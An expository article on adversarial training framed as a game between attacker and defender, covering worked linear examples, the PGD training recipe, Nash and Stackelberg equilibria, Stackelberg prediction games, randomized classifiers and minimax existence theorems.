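# Adversarial training as a two-player game: equilibria, convergence and guarantees

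## What game do attacker and defender play in adversarial training?

Adversarial training is a method for making a classifier, a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, harder to fool. Many classifiers that label ordinary images almost perfectly fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the program gives the wrong label. Adversarial training generates such inputs while the classifier is still learning and trains it on them. The inputs are altered to fool the current classifier, and the classifier then changes in response, so researchers describe the procedure as a game between an attacker, who picks the alterations, and a defender, who picks the classifier. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which made the method fast enough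 to be practical, already mentioned this interpretation.

### A linear classifier, worked by hand

A linear classifier multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the total, +1 or −1. For example, with weights w = (1, −2, 3), the input x = (0.5, 0.1, 0.2) has a score of 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.9, so the classifier outputs +1, which matches the true label y = +1.

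Now suppose an attacker can change each feature by at most ε = 0.2. This is called an l-infinity budget because the l-infinity norm of a vector is its largest entry in absolute value. The limit applies to each feature separately, with no separate limit on the total change. The attacker wants to lower the score. Lowering the first feature by 0.2 reduces the score by 0.2, raising the second by 0.2 reduces it by 0.4, and lowering the third by 0.2 reduces it by 0.6. The altered input (0.3, 0.3, 0.0) has a score of −0.3, so the classifier now gets it wrong.

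The attacker can't do better. An alteration δ changes the score by the sum of the terms $w_i\delta_i$, no term can fall below $-\varepsilon|w_i|$, and the budget lets the attacker push all of them to that limit at once. For either label the worst alteration is therefore

$$\delta^* = -\,y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w),$$

and it lowers the margin (the score times the true label) by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights, 6 in the example. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, point out that x does not appear in the formula. Every input with the same label gets the same push toward the boundary.

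Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used this to explain why tiny changes do so much damage. If there are n features and their weights have average size m, the worst alteration moves the score by εmn, which grows with the number of features while the change to each one stays small. For a 28-by-28 image (784 pixels) with weights of size 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the worst alteration moves the score by 3.92. Random changes of ±0.1 typically move it by about 0.14, because most of them cancel. In their test, a logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs probabilities) had a 1.6% error rate when telling handwritten 3s from 7s, which rose to 99% when they altered each pixel by a quarter of its range.

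The same arithmetic shows why the defender needs to train against an attacker rather than on random noise. Neural networks trained on randomly perturbed digits still misclassified 86% to 90% of attacked images, about as many as a network with no special training (89.4%). Training on attacked images reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

They also argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they, too, behave almost linearly. This argument has held up less well, since *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are markedly less linear along the direction of the attack than along random directions. The formula is exact for linear classifiers but only a first guess for deep networks.

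### The objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the problem the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big].$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, D for the distribution of labelled inputs, and L for the loss, which is large when the model does badly. The threat set B(x) contains every altered version of x that the attacker may submit, such as all images within l-infinity distance ε of the original. The inner maximization is the search inside the brackets for the highest loss, with the model held fixed. The expected value of that maximum loss is the adversarial risk, and the outer minimization is the defender's adjustment of θ to lower it. If the loss counts errors, adversarial risk is one minus robust accuracy, the share of inputs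 that the model classifies correctly under the worst allowed alteration.

For a linear classifier the inner maximization disappears into a formula. Logistic regression has the loss log(1 + exp(−margin)), and the attacker lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, so the defender can minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\,\log\!\big(1+\exp(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w\cdot x+b))\big)$$

directly, with b the constant term of the score and no attacker in sight. This looks like the familiar practice of penalizing large weights. It differs in one respect that Goodfellow and colleagues stress: the penalty sits inside the loss, so it fades on inputs that the model already classifies with a wide margin.

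The defender wants to minimize errors, but the error count is flat almost everywhere, so gradient methods can't minimize it directly. Training therefore uses a surrogate loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label. This changes the game slightly, because the point with the highest cross-entropy may not be one that the model misclassifies. Suppose a threat set holds two points. At the first, the model gives the true label probability 0.40 and two wrong labels 0.30 each. At the second, it gives the true label 0.45 and a single wrong label 0.55. The first has the higher cross-entropy (0.92 against 0.80), so an attacker who maximizes cross-entropy submits it, and the model classifies it correctly, even though it would have misclassified the second.

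### One round of training

The worst-case perturbation for a deep network has no closed form, so Mądry and colleagues search for it with projected gradient descent (PGD), run on the negative of the loss so that each step aims to increase the loss. Their recipe for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, uses pixel values from 0 to 255 and ε = 8. On a scale from 0 to 1 that is about 0.031, which *Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) gives as a typical budget for these images. A round of training goes as follows.

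1. Draw a small batch of labelled images.
2. Shift every pixel by a random amount within the budget, to get a starting point.
3. With the network fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move each pixel 2 units in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any pixel that has strayed more than 8 units from its original value to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
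5. Repeat the last two operations until the attack has taken seven steps.
6. Compute the gradient of the loss on the altered images with respect to the network's weights, and move the weights a little way downhill.

The next batch then meets a slightly different network and gets fresh attacks. In symbols, with step size α and $\Pi$ for the projection, each attack step is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{B(x)}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big).$$

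Suppose one pixel has original value 100 and random start 103. If making it brighter keeps raising the loss, the pixel goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts to 108. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient because, as in the linear example, when each feature has its own limit, a full step in every feature raises a locally linear loss the most. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attack that Goodfellow and colleagues used, takes a single step of size ε from the original image.

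The weight update treats the altered images as fixed, even though the attack would produce different images for a different network. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimization, justifies treating them as fixed when the loss is smooth and the attack finds an exact maximum, but neither condition holds for seven steps of PGD on a deep network.

In 2017 this recipe produced a network with 87.3% accuracy on unaltered test images, 50.0% against the seven-step attack and 45.8% against the same attack run for twenty steps. Accuracy against a particular attack is only an upper estimate of robust accuracy, because a better search might find failures that this one missed. The same architecture reached 95.2% on unaltered images after ordinary training, and a gap persists in later models. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that even the ten most robust models in each of its tracks are 4.6 to 15.1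 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the median standard model.

### Players, strategies and payoffs

The defender's strategy is a choice of θ. The attacker's strategy is a rule φ that assigns to every labelled input a point in its threat set, so it is a plan for all images and not one doctored picture. The payoff is the expected loss

$$R(\theta,\varphi)=\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,\varphi(x,y),y)\big].$$

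The game is zero-sum because the attacker receives R and the defender receives −R. Real attackers may have their own goals and costs, in which case the game is not zero-sum. Since the attacker's rule can treat each input separately, the attacker's best possible payoff against a given θ equals the adversarial risk. One program plays both sides during training, but after release the attacker is someone else, who may have studied the finished model.

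These strategies are pure, meaning each player chooses a single θ or φ. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. A defender who plays a mixed strategy draws a model at random for each query. The result is a randomized classifier, which can give the same input different labels on different queries.

A best response is a player's best strategy against a fixed strategy of the other player. The PGD steps approximate the attacker's best response to the current network, and the weight update moves the defender a short way toward a best response to the current attacks. Balcan and colleagues study the idealized version, in which each player in turn plays an exact best response to the other's latest move.

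In a Nash equilibrium each strategy is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing alone:

$$R(\theta^*,\varphi)\;\le\;R(\theta^*,\varphi^*)\;\le\;R(\theta,\varphi^*)\quad\text{for all }\theta,\varphi.$$

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the players move in order. The defender, as leader, commits to the θ* that minimizes $\max_\varphi R(\theta,\varphi)$, anticipating the attacker's best response, and the attacker then plays that response. This is the same min-max objective. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, emphasize this order of moves because much earlier work had analysed adversarial training with concepts from simultaneous-move games.

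### Why the order of moves matters

Matching pennies is the smallest game in which the order of play matters. Each player shows heads or tails. The attacker wins a unit if the coins match, and the defender wins a unit if they don't. We can think of the defender's heads and tails as two classifiers, each defeated by one attack. The entries are the defender's loss.

| | Attacker plays heads | Attacker plays tails |
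|---|---|---|
| Defender plays heads | 1 | −1 |
| Defender plays tails | −1 | 1 |

With pure strategies, whoever moves second wins. If the defender commits first, the attacker matches and the loss is 1. If the attacker commits first, the defender avoids the match and the loss is −1. No cell of the table is a Nash equilibrium, because in each one a player would gain by switching.

Now suppose the defender plays heads with probability p, and the attacker sees p but not the result of the coin flip. Playing heads gives the attacker an average payoff of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and playing tails gives 1 − 2p, so the attacker chooses the larger and gets |2p − 1|. The defender minimizes this by choosing p = 1/2, which makes the average loss 0. By symmetry, an attacker who commits first can also guarantee 0 and no more. The order of play therefore no longer matters, and it is a mixed Nash equilibrium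 for both players to choose heads with probability 1/2. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two values are equal in finite zero-sum games, and Endriss (2024), in *Zero-Sum Games*, uses this same game to show that the result depends on allowing mixed strategies.

One half of that equality needs no theorem. In any zero-sum game

$$\max_{\varphi}\min_{\theta}R(\theta,\varphi)\;\le\;\min_{\theta}\max_{\varphi}R(\theta,\varphi).$$

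For any θ₀ and φ₀, the smallest loss against φ₀ is at most R(θ₀, φ₀), which is at most the largest loss for θ₀. Maximizing the first quantity over φ₀ and minimizing the last over θ₀ gives the inequality. The same argument holds with infinitely many strategies, where a minimum or maximum may exist only as a limit. The inequality means that neither player does worse by moving second. The difference between its two sides, called the duality gap, is 2 in matching pennies with pure strategies and 0 with mixed strategies.

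Some games with smooth payoffs behave like matching pennies. In Jin and colleagues' example, one player picks x to minimize sin(x + y) and the other picks y to maximize it. For any x, some y brings the payoff to 1, and for any y, some x brings it to −1, so a pure Nash equilibrium would need a payoff of both 1 and −1. A Stackelberg equilibrium still exists, and Jin and colleagues note that one always does when the payoff is continuous and both strategy sets are closed and bounded. The gap between moving first and moving second closes without mixing if the payoff is convex in the minimizing player's choice and concave in the other's, but a deep network's loss meets neither condition. Mixing helps because the expected payoff is linear in each player's probabilities, although with infinitely many classifiers and attacks it takes further theorems to show that mixing closes the gap.

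In a zero-sum game, every Nash equilibrium is therefore also a Stackelberg equilibrium. The converse can fail, for example when the defender leads with heads and the attacker matches. In *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) prove that the two concepts coincide when the gap is zero, but note that the gap is usually nonzero in the learning games they consider.

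The gap bounds how much a defender could gain from secrecy. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compares the two orders of play in games where each side picks from a short list of models. One of these games, on CIFAR-10, had a pure Nash equilibrium with 70.53% accuracy under attack, and announcing the defender's choice in advance did not reduce that accuracy. Without a pure equilibrium, a defender who has to announce one model can do worse than one who keeps the choice secret.

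Randomizing can help only a player who must choose without seeing the other's choice, so the player who moves last gains nothing from it. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) show in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* that against any fixed classifier, even a randomized one, the attacker always has a best response that sends each input to a single point.

### Equilibrium, convergence and robustness are different things

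Whether an equilibrium exists depends only on the payoff and the allowed strategies, not on the training algorithm, so a proof that one exists doesn't show that training converges to it. An equilibrium can also be bad for the defender. Suppose there are two equally likely inputs, one at 0 with label −1 and one at 1 with label +1, and the attacker can move each by up to 0.5. If the attacker moves both to 0.5 and the defender always predicts +1, neither can gain by changing strategy, because any prediction at 0.5 is wrong half the time and no attack affects a constant prediction. This is a pure Nash equilibrium with a robust accuracy of 50%.

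Whether training reaches an equilibrium also depends on the algorithm. Balcan and colleagues analyse a linear game that has a pure Nash equilibrium with a unique, robust classifier. They prove that alternating best responses, an idealized form of the standard training procedure, can still fail to converge. Conversely, a defender can find a model with low adversarial risk in a game that has no pure equilibrium, since low risk requires only a good first move.

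Anyone who deploys the model also needs to know whether it withstands attacks that training never used. Mądry and colleagues trained networks against FGSM with a large budget, and the networks learned to handle the narrow set of images that this attack produces but showed no robustness to PGD. Such training succeeds at minimizing its own loss, but only solves a game against a weaker attacker. Published defenses have also repeatedly been tested against attacks that were too weak. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes how stronger attacks exposed inflated robustness estimates, and how AutoAttack, a fixed collection of diverse attacks, became a standard test. Solving the inner maximization exactly would remove the problem for the inputs it covers, because a model with low loss at the worst point of a threat set has low loss everywhere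 in it. PGD finds a bad point but doesn't certify that it is the worst.

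## What changes when the attacker has goals and costs of its own?

The game so far has been zero-sum, and its threat set makes every alteration either allowed without penalty or forbidden. That suits a worst-case guarantee but describes a spammer poorly. A spammer wants people to read an advertisement, doesn't care what the filter does with other people's mail, and loses sales when a rewrite makes the message less persuasive. Computer scientists were studying attackers of this kind ten years before adversarial training. In their games, the defender can do better than in the worst case, because the attacker doesn't want everything the defender fears. But a defender who keeps retraining on the latest attacks can do worse each time.

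### From spam filters to prediction games

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues treated classification as a game between a classifier and an adversary who alters data to gain something. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), by Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, Nash equilibria of this game quickly became too complex to compute, so Dalvi's team used a sequence of moves instead. The defender trains on clean data, the attacker finds the best alteration against that classifier, and the defender then finds the best response. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016), Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio object that each player adapts only once, so the result need not be an equilibrium.

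In a small experiment, Rios Insua and colleagues filtered spam with a naive Bayes classifier, which treats the features of a message as independent pieces of evidence. The filter sorted 88.6% of messages correctly. They then let a spammer add to each spam message one word that is common in legitimate mail. Accuracy fell to 76.1%, and the share of spam that got through rose from 19% to 50%. The filter blocked as much legitimate mail as before because the spammer had no reason to alter it, whereas a zero-sum attacker would have altered it too.

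Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer put such conflicts into a general form in 2011, which they called a Stackelberg prediction game. The defender, whom this literature calls the learner, commits to a model w. The attacker, or data provider, sees w and changes the data X to minimize a cost of its own. The learner's problem is

$$\min_{w}\; C_L\big(w, X^*(w)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad X^*(w)\in\arg\min_{X'} C_P(w,X').$$

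This is a bilevel problem, with one optimization nested inside another. Adversarial training has the same structure, with $C_P=-C_L$ inside the threat set and an infinite cost outside it. In 2012 Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer studied the version in which both sides choose simultaneously, which fits a spammer who can't inspect the filter before writing.

If the provider has several equally good answers, the learner's problem is not well defined without a rule for which one the provider picks. Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2019), in *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games*, describe two conventions. An optimistic learner assumes that the provider breaks ties in the learner's favour, and a pessimistic learner assumes that the provider breaks them against the learner. In the next example, the provider always has exactly one best answer, so the issue does not arise.

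### A least-squares game, worked by hand

Suppose the learner predicts a number y from features x with the linear rule w·x and pays the squared error. The provider wants the prediction to be z instead and pays for every change to the features, so it chooses x′ to minimize

$$(w\cdot x'-z)^2+\gamma\|x'-x\|^2 .$$

A larger γ makes alterations more expensive. Setting the derivative to zero gives $(w\cdot x'-z)\,w+\gamma(x'-x)=0$, so the provider moves x only along the direction of w. Taking the dot product with w and writing $\alpha=\|w\|^2/\gamma$ gives the prediction after manipulation:

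$$w\cdot x'=\frac{w\cdot x+\alpha z}{1+\alpha}.$$

The resulting prediction is a weighted average of the prediction on unaltered data and the provider's target. It moves closer to the target when the model's weights are larger or the penalty for altering the data is smaller.

For example, with a single data point x = 1, y = 1, z = 0 and with γ = 1, the provider answers x′ = 1/(1 + w²). The prediction is then w/(1 + w²), which has a maximum of 1/2 at w = 1. A learner who anticipates the provider therefore picks w = 1 and has a loss of (1 − 1/2)² = 1/4.

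A learner who doesn't anticipate the provider's response instead refits to the last data it saw. On the original data, w = 1 fits perfectly, so this learner starts, by luck, at the best possible weight. The provider responds with x′ = 1/2. The weight w = 2 fits that data perfectly, so the learner switches to it, and the provider responds with x′ = 1/5. Each refit replaces w with 1 + w².

| Learner's weight w | Provider's answer x′ | Prediction wx′ | Learner's loss |
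|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 1/26 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| 26 | 1/677 | 0.04 | 0.92 |

The loss climbs toward 1, which is what the learner would pay for ignoring the data and always predicting 0.

Refitting fails here because it treats the altered data as fixed. At w = 1, with x′ held at 1/2, the derivative of the learner's loss is −1/2, so a larger weight appears to reduce the loss. But a larger weight also makes the provider alter the data more, and the two effects cancel exactly. In adversarial training, Danskin's theorem justifies holding the altered data fixed because an exact attack maximizes the learner's own loss, so a small shift in the attack has no first-order effect on that loss. This justification doesn't apply when the provider optimizes a different objective.

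Research on performative prediction, which covers any model whose deployment changes the data it will meet, has names for the same distinction. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) call a model stable if it is the best fit to the data it brings about, and optimal if it has the lowest loss once the data have reacted. In general, neither property implies the other. In the example, w = 1 is optimal, but no stable model exists because w = 1 + w² has no real solution. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that repeated refitting reaches a stable model when the loss is strongly convex enough and the data react smoothly enough. The example violates the first requirement because the loss becomes almost flat in w as x′ shrinks toward zero.

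### When does the simultaneous game have one equilibrium?

A pure Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game also requires that the learner cannot gain by changing its model, so the example has a Stackelberg solution but no pure equilibrium. The usual existence theorem requires continuous costs, each convex in the player's own choice, and strategy sets that are convex, closed and bounded. The learner's weights here are unbounded. Capping them at 10 in absolute value creates an equilibrium, but a poor one in which the learner chooses the cap, the provider responds with 1/101, and the loss is 0.81.

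A penalty on large weights works better. Suppose we add w²/4 to the learner's loss, with the coefficient chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The learner's best response to x′ is then x′/(x′² + 1/4), and the only equilibrium is w = 1, x′ = 1/2. Starting from the original data, repeated refitting also converges to this equilibrium, with successive weights of 0.80, 0.98 and 1.00.

Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer gave conditions under which their games have exactly one equilibrium. They restricted the learner to particular families of model, such as logistic regression. A theorem that J. B. Rosen published in 1965 shows why penalties help. It uses the gradient of each player's cost with respect to that player's own choice. The derivatives of these gradients with respect to everyone's choices form a matrix. If this matrix is positive definite everywhere, possibly after rescaling each player's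 rows by a positive constant, the equilibrium is unique. Roughly, this means that the curvature of each player's cost in its own choice outweighs the influence of the other players. A quadratic penalty adds to that curvature, so on bounded strategy sets a heavy enough penalty on each side guarantees uniqueness. *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners* (Tong, Yu and colleagues, 2018) uses Rosen's theorem for a related game. The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the example above has a unique equilibrium with a lighter penalty than the theorem requires.

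Moving first is an advantage in this penalized game, but never in a zero-sum game. In the simultaneous equilibrium, the learner's total loss is 0.50, with 0.25 from error and 0.25 from the penalty. If the learner commits first and anticipates the provider's response, it chooses w of about 0.64 and its total loss falls to 0.40.

### Finding the best model, not just a good one

Anticipating the provider is easy with one data point. With thousands of features, the learner has to minimize

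$$\sum_i\left(\frac{w\cdot x_i+\alpha z_i}{1+\alpha}-y_i\right)^2,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\|w\|^2}{\gamma},$$

which is not convex. Even the one-point example can defeat gradient descent: from w = −2 the loss slopes downward forever toward more negative weights and approaches 1, while the minimum of 1/4 lies on the other side of a hill. Bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, so for this one to be solvable exactly is a stroke of luck.

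Nicholas Bishop, Long Tran-Thanh and Enrico Gerding found the first such method in 2020. It guesses a value q and checks whether any model has a loss below q. Multiplying out the denominator reduces this to checking whether a quadratic function of w and α can be negative under a single quadratic constraint, $\|w\|^2=\gamma\alpha$. By the S-lemma, the function is never negative under this constraint exactly when adding some multiple λ of $\|w\|^2-\gamma\alpha$ makes it nonnegative everywhere. A semidefinite program, a convex optimization over matrices with no negative eigenvalues, can search for that λ. The method then halves the range of possible values of q and repeats.

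Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, noticed that the guessing is unnecessary. The value q enters the matrix condition linearly, so a single semidefinite program can maximize q and find λ together. In the one-point example the answer is q = 1/4 and λ = 1, and anyone can check it:

$$(1+\alpha-w)^2-\tfrac14(1+\alpha)^2+(w^2-\alpha)=2\Big(w-\tfrac{1+\alpha}{2}\Big)^2+\Big(\tfrac{\alpha-1}{2}\Big)^2 .$$

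The right side is never negative, and the last bracket on the left is zero because α = w². The learner's loss is (1 + α − w)²/(1 + α)², so it is at least 1/4 for every weight w. The S-lemma guarantees that a certificate of this kind exists for any data set.

Wang and colleagues used a change of coordinates to make most of the matrix diagonal, which turns the semidefinite program into a second-order cone program, an easier type of convex problem. The work per iteration then grows linearly with the number of features instead of cubically. With 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, the 2020 method took 7,496 seconds because it had to solve about 30 semidefinite programs. The single semidefinite program took 178 seconds, and the cone program took 0.371 seconds. They report a speedup of more than 20,000 times, but this excludes the 0.405 seconds that the change of coordinates takes. With that time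 included, the speedup is about 9,700 times.

A reformulation from 2022 removes the cone program as well. Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, restate it as the substitution

$$\tilde w=\frac{2w}{\sqrt{\gamma}\,(1+\alpha)},\qquad \tilde\alpha=\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha+1}.$$

The new variables satisfy $\|\tilde w\|^2+\tilde\alpha^2=1$, and the manipulated prediction is linear in them, so the learner faces an ordinary least-squares problem on the surface of a sphere. In the example, the sphere is a circle, the prediction is $\tilde w/2$, and the best point is $\tilde w=1$, which again corresponds to w = 1. The learner who keeps refitting instead moves along this circle toward $\tilde\alpha=1$, which corresponds to infinite weights.

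Wei and colleagues' algorithm keeps two copies of the unknown point. One minimizes the squared error without regard to the sphere, the other stays on the sphere, and a running correction pulls them together. Updating the first copy means solving a linear system with the same matrix every time, so the program factorizes the matrix once and reuses the result. In a test on sparse data with 15,000 examples and 30,000 features, where one entry in 10,000 was nonzero, the cone program took 342 seconds, an earlier iterative solver for the sphere problem took 1.35, and the new algorithm took 0.68. The ranking depends on the data. With 90,000 examples the earlier solver was faster (2.8 seconds against 9.0), and on dense data with 20,000 examples and 10,000 features the two were about equal (16.1 and 16.5 seconds).

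The claim of "global optimality" in their title is less well supported than the claim of speed. They prove that the algorithm's limit points satisfy the first-order conditions for an optimum and infer that these points are global optima. In the one-point example, w = −1 also satisfies those conditions, but it has the highest loss of any weight, 9/4. In their experiments on real data, however, the algorithm came within 0.01% of the cone program's optimum every time.

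All of this depends on squared losses and a linear model. For other games, Naveiro and Ríos Insua simulate the attacker's optimization as a series of gradient steps and differentiate the defender's payoff through the whole series, so the defender's update accounts for how the attack will change. One version runs fast but uses memory to store every intermediate attack. The other stores none, but its running time grows with the number of quantities the attacker controls. They tried the first version on 4,898 white wines, with a rival producer who doctored the measurements to push predicted quality toward zero. As the rival's stake in the outcome grew, the error of an ordinary ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) rose, while the error of the model trained against the rival stayed almost flat. Training took about two minutes for a model with only 11 weights. The method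 finds a local solution, with no certificate like the one above.

### When the defender should randomize

The learner in these games announces one model. Several researchers found that a defender who is allowed to randomize should sometimes do so. Yevgeniy Vorobeychik and Bo Li (2014) compared picking one of two classifiers with randomizing evenly between them, and worked out when each is better. Samuel Rota Bulò and colleagues (2016) let both players in a prediction game choose probability distributions over their strategies. Dritsoula and colleagues derived the randomization from the players' payoffs, without assuming a form for the classifier.

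In this game the attacker picks a pattern of behaviour v, earns a reward R(v) whether or not the defender notices, and loses a fixed amount if the defender flags the pattern. The defender's payoff is the negative of the attacker's, minus a penalty for false alarms. As a made-up example, suppose one user in five is an attacker, who can attack mildly for a reward of 1 or aggressively for a reward of 3, and loses 4 if detected. Innocent users look like aggressive attackers 10% of the time and like mild ones otherwise, and the defender loses 2 for each false alarm.

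There are four innocent users for every attacker, so a defender who flags the aggressive pattern loses 4 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.8 to false alarms per attacker. Flagging the mild pattern would lose 7.2, more than the 4 that a detection is worth, so the defender never does that. If the defender always flags aggressive behaviour, the attacker turns mild, and the defender gets false alarms without any detections. If the defender then stops flagging, the attacker turns aggressive again, so no pair of pure strategies is stable. In equilibrium, the defender flags the aggressive pattern half the time, which makes both attacks worth 1 to the attacker. The attacker is aggressive 20% of the time, so the defender's expected gain from flagging, 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, equals the loss from false alarms.

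Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender needs only to pick a threshold on R(v) at random and flag every pattern whose reward is at or above it. With 20 patterns, this cuts the number of classifiers to consider from 1,048,576 to 21. The proof relies on the game being almost zero-sum: the attacker's choice doesn't affect the false alarms, so both players have the same best responses as in a zero-sum game. The proof also assumes that the attacker keeps the reward after being detected. This is reasonable for fake news, which has already spread by the time someone catches it, but they acknowledge that it fails for a spam filter that blocks a message before anyone reads it.

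The people who alter the data aren't always attackers in the ordinary sense. Loan applicants, for example, may rearrange their finances to pass a bank's test because they want the loan. Strategic classification studies such cases. The learner publishes a rule, everyone prefers acceptance, and each person changes their features if the gain exceeds the cost. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, ask when a random rule beats every fixed one. Their theorem assumes that the best fixed rule still makes errors, and that there are two equally good fixed rules for which no single way of altering one's features is a best response to both.

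For example, suppose a bank can check only one of two documents. Qualified applicants have both, and unqualified ones have neither but can forge them. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection to an applicant, and each forgery costs 1.5. If the bank announces which document it will check, every unqualified applicant forges it and gets in. If the bank instead chooses the document by tossing a fair coin for each applicant, one forgery costs 1.5 for an expected gain of 1, and two cost 3 for a gain of 2. Nobody then has a reason to forge, so the bank makes no errors.

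The theorem is false as stated, however, because its proof assumes that gaming always hurts the learner. It fails in a version of the example where the applicants without documents are creditworthy people who can obtain each one honestly for 1.5, and a few bad risks already hold both. The theorem's two conditions still hold there. If the bank announces which document it will check, the creditworthy applicants get that document and the bank rightly accepts them. If it chooses by a fair coin, they give up and the bank wrongly rejects them, and no other odds beat a fixed rule. So randomizing helps when it discourages the people who should fail. Geary and Gouk also note that regulation may limit its use, and a bank might well struggle to defend deciding loans partly by chance.

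### Misjudging the attacker

Each of these solutions assumes that the defender knows what the attacker wants and what alterations cost. Rios Insua and colleagues consider this assumption the weakest point of the approach, since attackers have good reason to hide both.

In the one-point game with a true γ of 1, a learner loses more by misjudging the attacker's cost of making alterations. A learner who believes γ is 4 chooses w = 2, expects a perfect prediction and loses 0.36. A learner who believes γ is 1/4 chooses w = 1/2 and also loses 0.36. Either could have lost only 0.25 by knowing the true γ. If the attacker stays away, however, the first learner predicts 2 and loses 1, while the second predicts 0.5 and loses 0.25. In this example, overestimating the attacker is therefore safer than underestimating it.

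Tong and colleagues found something similar in experiments. In their game a single attacker sends the same altered data to n learners, much as spammers send one template to many companies. They replace each learner's loss with an upper bound, and the resulting approximate game has a unique equilibrium, in which every learner minimizes

$$\|X\theta-y\|^2+\frac{\beta(n+1)}{2\lambda^2}\,\|z-y\|^2\,\|\theta\|^4 .$$

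Here θ holds the model's weights, β is the probability that the attacker has altered an input, and λ is the attacker's cost of altering. The formula represents the attacker only as a penalty on large weights, which grows when attacks are more frequent, when λ is lower, or when the attacker aims for larger changes in the predictions. Tong and colleagues then gave the learners wrong values of β, λ and the target z. On wine-quality data, the equilibrium model still beat ordinary, ridge and lasso regression (lasso penalizes the absolute size of the weights). On PDF files that might contain malware, it was most robust when the learners had overestimated the attacker. This caution made it less accurate than lasso on the PDF data when nobody attacked.

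Bayesian versions replace the guess with a probability distribution. In a Bayesian game, each player has a type, such as the attacker's true costs, that the other player can't see, and each chooses the strategy that is best on average over the other's possible types. Michael Großhans and colleagues applied this idea to regression in *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems* (2013). Suppose the learner in the one-point game assigns equal probability to γ = 1/4 and γ = 4. Minimizing the average loss gives w = 1 and an expected loss of 0.34. Choosing w as if γ were certain to be 4 gives an expected loss of 0.39, and choosing it as if γ were certain to be 1/4 gives 0.42.

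Standard Bayesian games still assume that both players know the distribution from which the types come. Rios Insua and colleagues doubt that attackers and defenders share this knowledge, and they propose adversarial risk analysis, which needs only the defender's own beliefs. The defender draws many possible attackers from those beliefs, computes the best attack for each one, and uses the frequencies of these attacks to forecast how the attacker will respond to a given model. It then picks the model with the best expected outcome. The result needn't be an equilibrium, and it is only as good as the beliefs behind it. The method is harder to apply when the attacker can't see the model, because the defender then has to forecast what the attacker expects the defender to do, which depends on what the attacker thinks the defender expects, and so on. Rios Insua and colleagues stop this regress at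 the level where the defender has no information left, and use an uninformative distribution there.

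## Does the game have an equilibrium?

Even if the defender knows exactly what the attacker wants, their game may have no equilibrium. For the zero-sum game of adversarial training, some published theorems show that there is no pure equilibrium, others that there is one, and others that the players may have to randomize. These results can all be true because they rest on different assumptions about which classifiers the defender may use and whether the attacker is penalized for altering an input.

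### Why the textbook theorems do not apply directly

John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. But an attacker who can move an image anywhere within a threat set has infinitely many pure strategies, and so does a defender who can set a network's weights to any real numbers. An infinite game can have a duality gap even when both players randomize. One example is the game in which two players each name a whole number and the larger wins. Whatever random method one player commits to, the other can name a number large enough to win 99% of the time.

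Maurice Sion's 1958 minimax theorem allows infinite strategy sets, but both must be convex and at least one must be compact, which in Euclidean space means closed and bounded. The payoff must also be roughly bowl-shaped in the minimizer's choice and dome-shaped in the maximizer's, and it may jump only in certain directions. Games over deep networks with pure strategies don't meet these conditions, since averaging the weights of two accurate networks can produce an inaccurate one.

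Mixed strategies solve the convexity problem, because a mixture of two probability distributions is again a probability distribution. But they don't remove the error loss's jump from 0 to 1 when an input crosses the decision boundary, and jumps of this kind can leave a game without an equilibrium. In 1957 Sion and Philip Wolfe described such a game, in which each player picks a number between 0 and 1 and the payoff is always −1, 0 or 1. Even with randomization, the maximizer can't guarantee an expected payoff above 1/3, and the minimizer can't hold it below 3/7.

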